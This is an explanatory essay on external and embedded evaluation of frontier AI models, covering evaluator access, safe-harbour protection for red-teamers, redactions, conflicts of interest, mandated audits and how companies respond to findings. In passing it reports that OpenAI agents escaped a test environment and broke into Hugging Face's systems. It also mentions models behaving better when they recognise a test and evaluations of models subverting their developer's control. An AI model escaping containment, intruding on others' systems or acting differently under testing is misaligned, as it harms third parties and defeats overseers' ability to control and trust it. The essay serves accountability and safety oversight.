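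Some outsiders also read internal documents. When METR assessed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, its reviewers saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning.

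Until recently, outsiders usually tested a nearly finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because the company may already have been using the model internally for months. The danger may also depend on how well the company monitors the model, which nobody can learn from the model's answers. And a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it is now an embedded evaluator, but the argument is sound.

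The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, without specifying what that means. Charnock and colleagues suggest black-box access (requests and replies only) for a minor update, grey-box access for a model much more capable than the last, and white-box access when the decision to release depends on the result.

### Terms of service and the call for a safe harbour

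Developers' terms of service usually ban attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. A researcher testing whether a chatbot will explain how to build a weapon has to try this, and may lose the account or be sued. The image-generator company Midjourney banned the artist Reid Southen while he was documenting how closely its pictures could resemble film frames.

In March 2024, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, by Longpre, Southen and colleagues, asked developers to promise two protections to people who test their models in good faith and follow their rules for disclosing flaws. Under a legal safe harbour, a developer would not sue these testers. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not close their accounts. More than 300 people signed an open letter supporting the proposal.

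Someone who wants to misuse a model could also claim to be a researcher. Under the proposal, developers could therefore let universities or other trusted bodies vet researchers, or give suspended researchers an independent appeal. Either would be fairer than leaving the decision to the company whose model is being criticised. But a safe harbour protects testers only from the company that grants it, and gives them no extra access.

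American copyright law bans people from breaking some digital locks. In October 2024 the Librarian of Congress declined to exempt this kind of AI research from the ban. The Register of Copyrights had advised that the obstacles researchers described came mainly from the companies' control of their own platforms. The companies' promises are more important as a result, because an exemption would not have stopped companies from closing researchers' accounts.

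Researchers also need somewhere to send what they find. The 34-author paper behind Longpre's 2025 talk proposes a standard form for reporting flaws, so that a developer can reproduce the problem, and recommends that developers run disclosure programmes that cover more than security bugs. A hospital could use the same form to report that a model drops allergies from long notes. At present it might tell only its software supplier, and other hospitals would have to find the fault for themselves.

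### What the companies agreed to in autumn 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's.

Anthropic began with six people from METR and gave them equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic was in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

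OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. The terms of three arrangements are public in some detail:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Eleven weeks for its first assessment | Four months | Six weeks |
| Subject | How much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research | Whether models try to subvert their developer's control | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work |
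| Talks with staff | About fifteen interviews | Freely only with staff OpenAI has approved | Not specified |
| What the company can remove | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
| Right to explain redactions | Yes | Yes | Yes |

METR took no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of its models, and devoted the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to the assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Transluce is also unpaid, though OpenAI covers its computing costs, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it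 asked for and what OpenAI refused.

OpenAI had promised more access than this. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale. She objects that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. She thinks interviews matter because employees can point out what an outsider has missed. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

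In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but agrees that it falls short of the promise. He thinks Goodfire's part looks like contract work, since its main readers will be OpenAI's researchers. On the scale of independence in *FLARE-AI*, all these evaluators are second parties, because the companies chose whom to invite.

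Accenture's position is the hardest to reconcile with independence. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. They had already formed a joint business group in December 2025 to help other companies adopt Claude, so Accenture could damage its own sales by reporting a serious fault in Claude.

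### What the companies keep back

Anthropic gives two reasons for not publishing everything its evaluators see. Some information could help people misuse a model, and some is commercially sensitive, such as how much computing power the company uses. Charnock and colleagues describe more specific risks. An evaluator who can see a model's word probabilities may be able to work out details of its design, and one who tests several companies' models may unintentionally pass one company's methods to another.

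Other industries protect similar secrets with temporary accounts, supervised reading rooms, records of which files an auditor opened, and legal penalties for leaks. These measures make it safer to show evidence to an evaluator, but they do not help the evaluator publish it.

Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, and Anthropic has described its right to redact as narrow. Yet METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic removed it, saying it wanted to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

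That reason may be good, especially to someone who worries about companies racing one another, but an outside reader cannot tell whether a redaction was necessary or just convenient. METR was still able to state its main conclusions about risk, disclose that the redactions mattered and list the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. Readers who trust METR can learn a lot from this, but those who don't have little they can check for themselves.

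OpenAI's terms also limit what outside testers can publish. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it by other means. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Transluce may test an internal-only model but not publish the results. If it found a serious fault in that model alone, the finding would go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board but not to the public. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also allows the company to request delays in publication, which gives it time to fix a dangerous flaw before attackers read about it. However, a delay without a fixed limit could also keep an embarrassing result from the public.

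### How much access an audit needs

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that all this access produces useful results. The outside inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in is a good reason to ask. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to answer seven questions agreed in advance. They could not send requests to the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, according to Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*

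Goyal and colleagues measured what extra access adds. They trained programs to act as auditors, then varied how far each program could see into a model, how many requests it could make, and how large the program was.

In the first task, the program had to estimate a fairness gap:

gap = | average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 2 |

The first task was to estimate the gap between two groups' approval rates. If a model approves 60% of applicants from one group and 50% from another, the gap is 10 percentage points. More requests and a larger auditing program improved the estimates more than access to the model's internal calculations did. In the second task, where a dishonest developer sometimes answered the auditor's question with the model's response to a different input, that access was decisive.

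The third task was to recognise lies told by four open-weight language models. Limited access to the models' internal calculations helped a great deal, and further access added little. Deeper access did not always help with kinds of lies that were absent from the auditor's training examples.

The first two experiments suggest that the access an auditor needs depends on the question. They used small models built for the purpose, so they do not show how much access an auditor needs at OpenAI. A group checking whether a hiring model treats men and women differently may do better with 10,000 requests from an ordinary account than with a week in the developer's office, but it needs inside access if it suspects the developer of tampering with the answers.

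### The Forum's conditions and the gaps in its rules

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of twelve evaluation organisations, set out five minimum conditions in its open letter of September 2026. In short, AI Evaluator Forum asks for:

- evaluators that no leading AI company owns or governs, that have no other significant business with the company they assess, and whose pay does not depend on their findings
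- several evaluation organisations with different kinds of expertise, free to explain where they disagree
- public findings and evidence, with redactions only to protect critical interests and only within a time limit
- protection from lawsuits and loss of funding after an unflattering report
- the same access as senior employees who do comparable work

The agreements of autumn 2026 meet some of the letter's conditions. Both companies invited more than one organisation, and METR and Transluce took no payment. But the access at OpenAI is clearly narrower than the conditions require, and Accenture seems to fail the condition on other business. The right to redact any non-public information is also much wider than the conditions allow.

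The Forum's members have ties to the industry. Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that many of them grew with funding from the effective altruism movement, some of whose donors are concerned that AI could cause a catastrophe, and that staff move between these groups and AI companies. The head of one member organisation, for instance, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics.

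The Forum also has a 19-page standard called AEF-1, which evaluators use to report the conditions they worked under. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, lists several conflicts that its checklist does not specifically ask about:

- **Past and future jobs.** The checklist asks whether an evaluator works for the company now. It does not ask about recent employment or a pending job offer. The scientific journal PNAS, by contrast, asks authors about the previous 48 months.
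- **Rivals.** An evaluator must report a competitor's stake in it, but the rule against outside control covers only the company under assessment. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI.
- **Future access.** An evaluator that hopes for another invitation has a reason to be gentle.
- **Family and donors.** The prompts can miss some relatives' interests, and a donor's stake in an AI company can go undisclosed.

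One of Bak-Coleman's examples is METR's assessment of Anthropic, in which an evaluator was discussing a job with the company. The checklist answer on simultaneous employment was correctly "No", but METR disclosed the talks in the same report. AEF-1 has a general rule that evaluators must disclose relevant conflicts, and METR's disclosure was consistent with it. A less careful evaluator could fill in the checklist truthfully without telling readers about the conflict, so Bak-Coleman is right that the prompts should be more specific. His Goodfire example is weaker, because nothing public suggests that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

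Stricter rules would make qualified people harder to find. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* notes that few people are qualified for this work and that many of them share friends, employers and ideas with the developers' staff. A ban on anyone who had worked at a leading company in the past four years would exclude some of the people who best understand how those companies train models. One compromise comes from medicine, where two American heart associations let panel members with a relevant tie join the discussion but not vote on the recommendations the tie affects.

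### What Illinois will require

Everything described so far depends on the companies' consent. From 2028, an Illinois law, SB 315, will require large frontier developers to undergo a yearly independent audit of how they handle catastrophic risks. The auditors must be competent and financially independent of the developers.

The law should make it harder for a company to avoid outside scrutiny by ending an agreement. Its effect will depend on how Illinois interprets "financially independent", since companies commonly hire and pay their own financial auditors. It will also do little for a hospital worried about missing allergies, because the audits cover only catastrophic risks. California, by contrast, will let evaluation organisations earn a state designation but will not require developers to use a designated organisation.

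### Whether companies act on what outsiders find

The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, is the largest attempt so far to track what happens to findings after publication. Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 449 reports that government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 separate findings about leading models.

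Most of the 1,120 findings did not call for a fix. The researchers picked out 211 that were unfavourable, were supported by evidence, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might count as a safety hazard under developers' own published policies. Of these, 179 met the researchers' criteria for significant risk.

They then looked for a specific and proportionate response to each, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A response counted only if the company documented it publicly and credited the finding. They found no such response to 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%. Governments had some form of policy response on record for 40 of the 211 findings, or 19%, but only one involved binding action.

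Companies did not necessarily ignore 86% of the findings. A company may repair a fault without announcing it, particularly if an announcement would help attackers or embarrass the company. It may have already known about the fault and see no reason to credit an outsider. Or it may have replaced the model before anyone asked for a repair.

The share of findings with a documented response is

share acted on × share of those actions that the company publicly credits to the finding.

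The study measured the product, which was 14%. The share acted on could be anything from 14% to 100%:

| Share of actions that companies publicly credit | Share of findings they would have acted on |
|---|---|
| 100% | 14% |
| 50% | 28% |
| 20% | 70% |
| 14% | 100% |

Nobody outside the companies knows which row is closest to the truth. The study also relies on judgments about whether each response was proportionate, and other researchers might judge differently. Casper signed the Forum's letter and has long argued for more access for outsiders, so he is not neutral about the remedy, though a low rate of response does not reflect well on outside evaluators.

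A company's response can be real and still fall outside the definition. After METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it expected Anthropic to revise the public version along the lines METR had discussed (METR, 2026). A more accurate report would help readers, but it would not add a safeguard.

For 86% of these findings, there is no record of whether the developer fixed the fault, so a hospital that reads about a dangerous one would have to test the model itself to find out. In the United States, when the National Transportation Safety Board sends a recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, the Secretary must reply in writing within 90 days, even if the answer is no. *Key Institutional Considerations* proposes something similar for AI. The company would document what it had done or why it disagreed, the evaluators would retest the model, and unresolved faults would stay on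 the record.

### The companies that Gender Shades named

The best evidence that an outside study can change products comes from face recognition. In 2017 Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' programs for guessing a person's gender from a photograph, using pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. *Gender Shades* (2018) reported error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men.

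Buolamwini sent the companies their results before publication. In August 2018 she and Deborah Raji ran the same test again, and added two companies that the first study had not named. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) gives the error rates for darker-skinned women:

| Company | First study (2017) | Follow-up (August 2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
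| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three companies that the first study named released new versions within seven months, and their errors fell most for the group they had served worst. The two companies it had not named did about as badly as the named companies had a year earlier. This is what one would expect if public criticism had caused the improvement.

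The comparison is incomplete because nobody had measured Amazon or Kairos in 2017. Those companies might have improved just as much from a worse start, or their products might always have been weaker. The follow-up also used the same photographs, so a company could have tuned its program to them without improving as much on other faces. Still, the speed and pattern of the changes make the study a likely cause, and IBM and Microsoft responded to it directly.

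Buolamwini and Gebru needed only the access any customer could buy. They gave each company a number that it could compare with its competitors', that a journalist could explain in one sentence, and that the company knew how to lower. Many findings about language models lack these advantages. A report that a model sometimes deceives its users may be more alarming, but the developer may not know how to fix the problem, and competitors' models may do the same.

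### Whether evaluation lends companies credibility they have not earned

Some critics think a weak outside check is worse than none, because it reassures the public and lets politicians put off real regulation. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. METR acknowledges that some of its employees have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties as close as some of these would have to decline the audit.

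The objection can be made precise. Suppose half of all AI companies handle a certain risk well. An evaluator gives a favourable report to 95% of the companies that do, and also to 80% of those that don't, because it sees too little to catch them. The chance that a company with a favourable report handles the risk well is

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) = 54%.

The report has raised a reader's confidence from 50% to 54%. If the evaluator had enough access to catch most of the careless companies, so that only 20% of them got a favourable report, it would rise to 83%. A company gains unearned credibility when its evaluator has the weaker access but the public assumes it has more.

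Evaluators reply that they can prevent this mistake by publishing their limits. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain the conditions of its work as essential to its agreement with OpenAI. METR has done more than reassure people. In its October review of Anthropic's argument about misalignment, it agreed that the risk was probably low but called the evidence inadequate to rule misalignment out.

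This is a good reply, but only for people who read the reports. Headline writers are more likely to mention that METR judged the risk low than that Anthropic had removed most of the key evidence. Supporters also point out that compulsory audits have not begun, so the alternative for now is to rely only on the companies. If a government used the embedded programmes as a reason to drop those audits, the critics' fear would have come true.

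In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, published on Just Security, Aswad (2026) asks whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. The answer depends partly on what happens after a bad result. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that the programmes may achieve little if findings have little influence on decisions about developing models. None of the published terms oblige Anthropic or OpenAI to delay a model because an evaluator objects.

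### What makes an outside test independent in practice

The researchers behind *Gender Shades* saw nothing of the companies' internal workings and could publish everything they found. METR saw a great deal at Anthropic and could publish only part of it. Which arrangement is better depends on the question, but an outside test deserves the name "independent" only if:

- The testers choose the questions and can follow an unexpected lead, which the seven fixed questions in the Hugging Face inquiry made difficult.
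- The company cannot block a finding, and someone other than the company settles disputes about redactions.
- The testers do not depend on the company's goodwill for their income, their next job or their next invitation.
- They have the access and time that their question requires.
- Someone else can check the result, by repeating the test or, if the evidence has to stay secret, by examining the same evidence separately.

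Testers can meet all five conditions fairly easily when an ordinary account gives them enough access. A university with suitable patient records could measure how often five commercial models leave out an allergy, publish the rates by company and repeat the test a year later, much as Raji and Buolamwini did. If the developers' terms of service allowed the work, their only role would be to sell access.

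The conditions are much harder to meet for questions about training, internal use or hidden misbehaviour, because the developer holds nearly all the evidence. Competing evaluators with the same access would help, since one could show that another had been too timid. A legal right of access that the company could not withdraw would also help, as would a neutral body to rule on redactions, like the one *Key Institutional Considerations* proposes for disputes over access. Until then, a practitioner who receives an embedded evaluator's report should read the terms the evaluator worked under before reading the conclusions.
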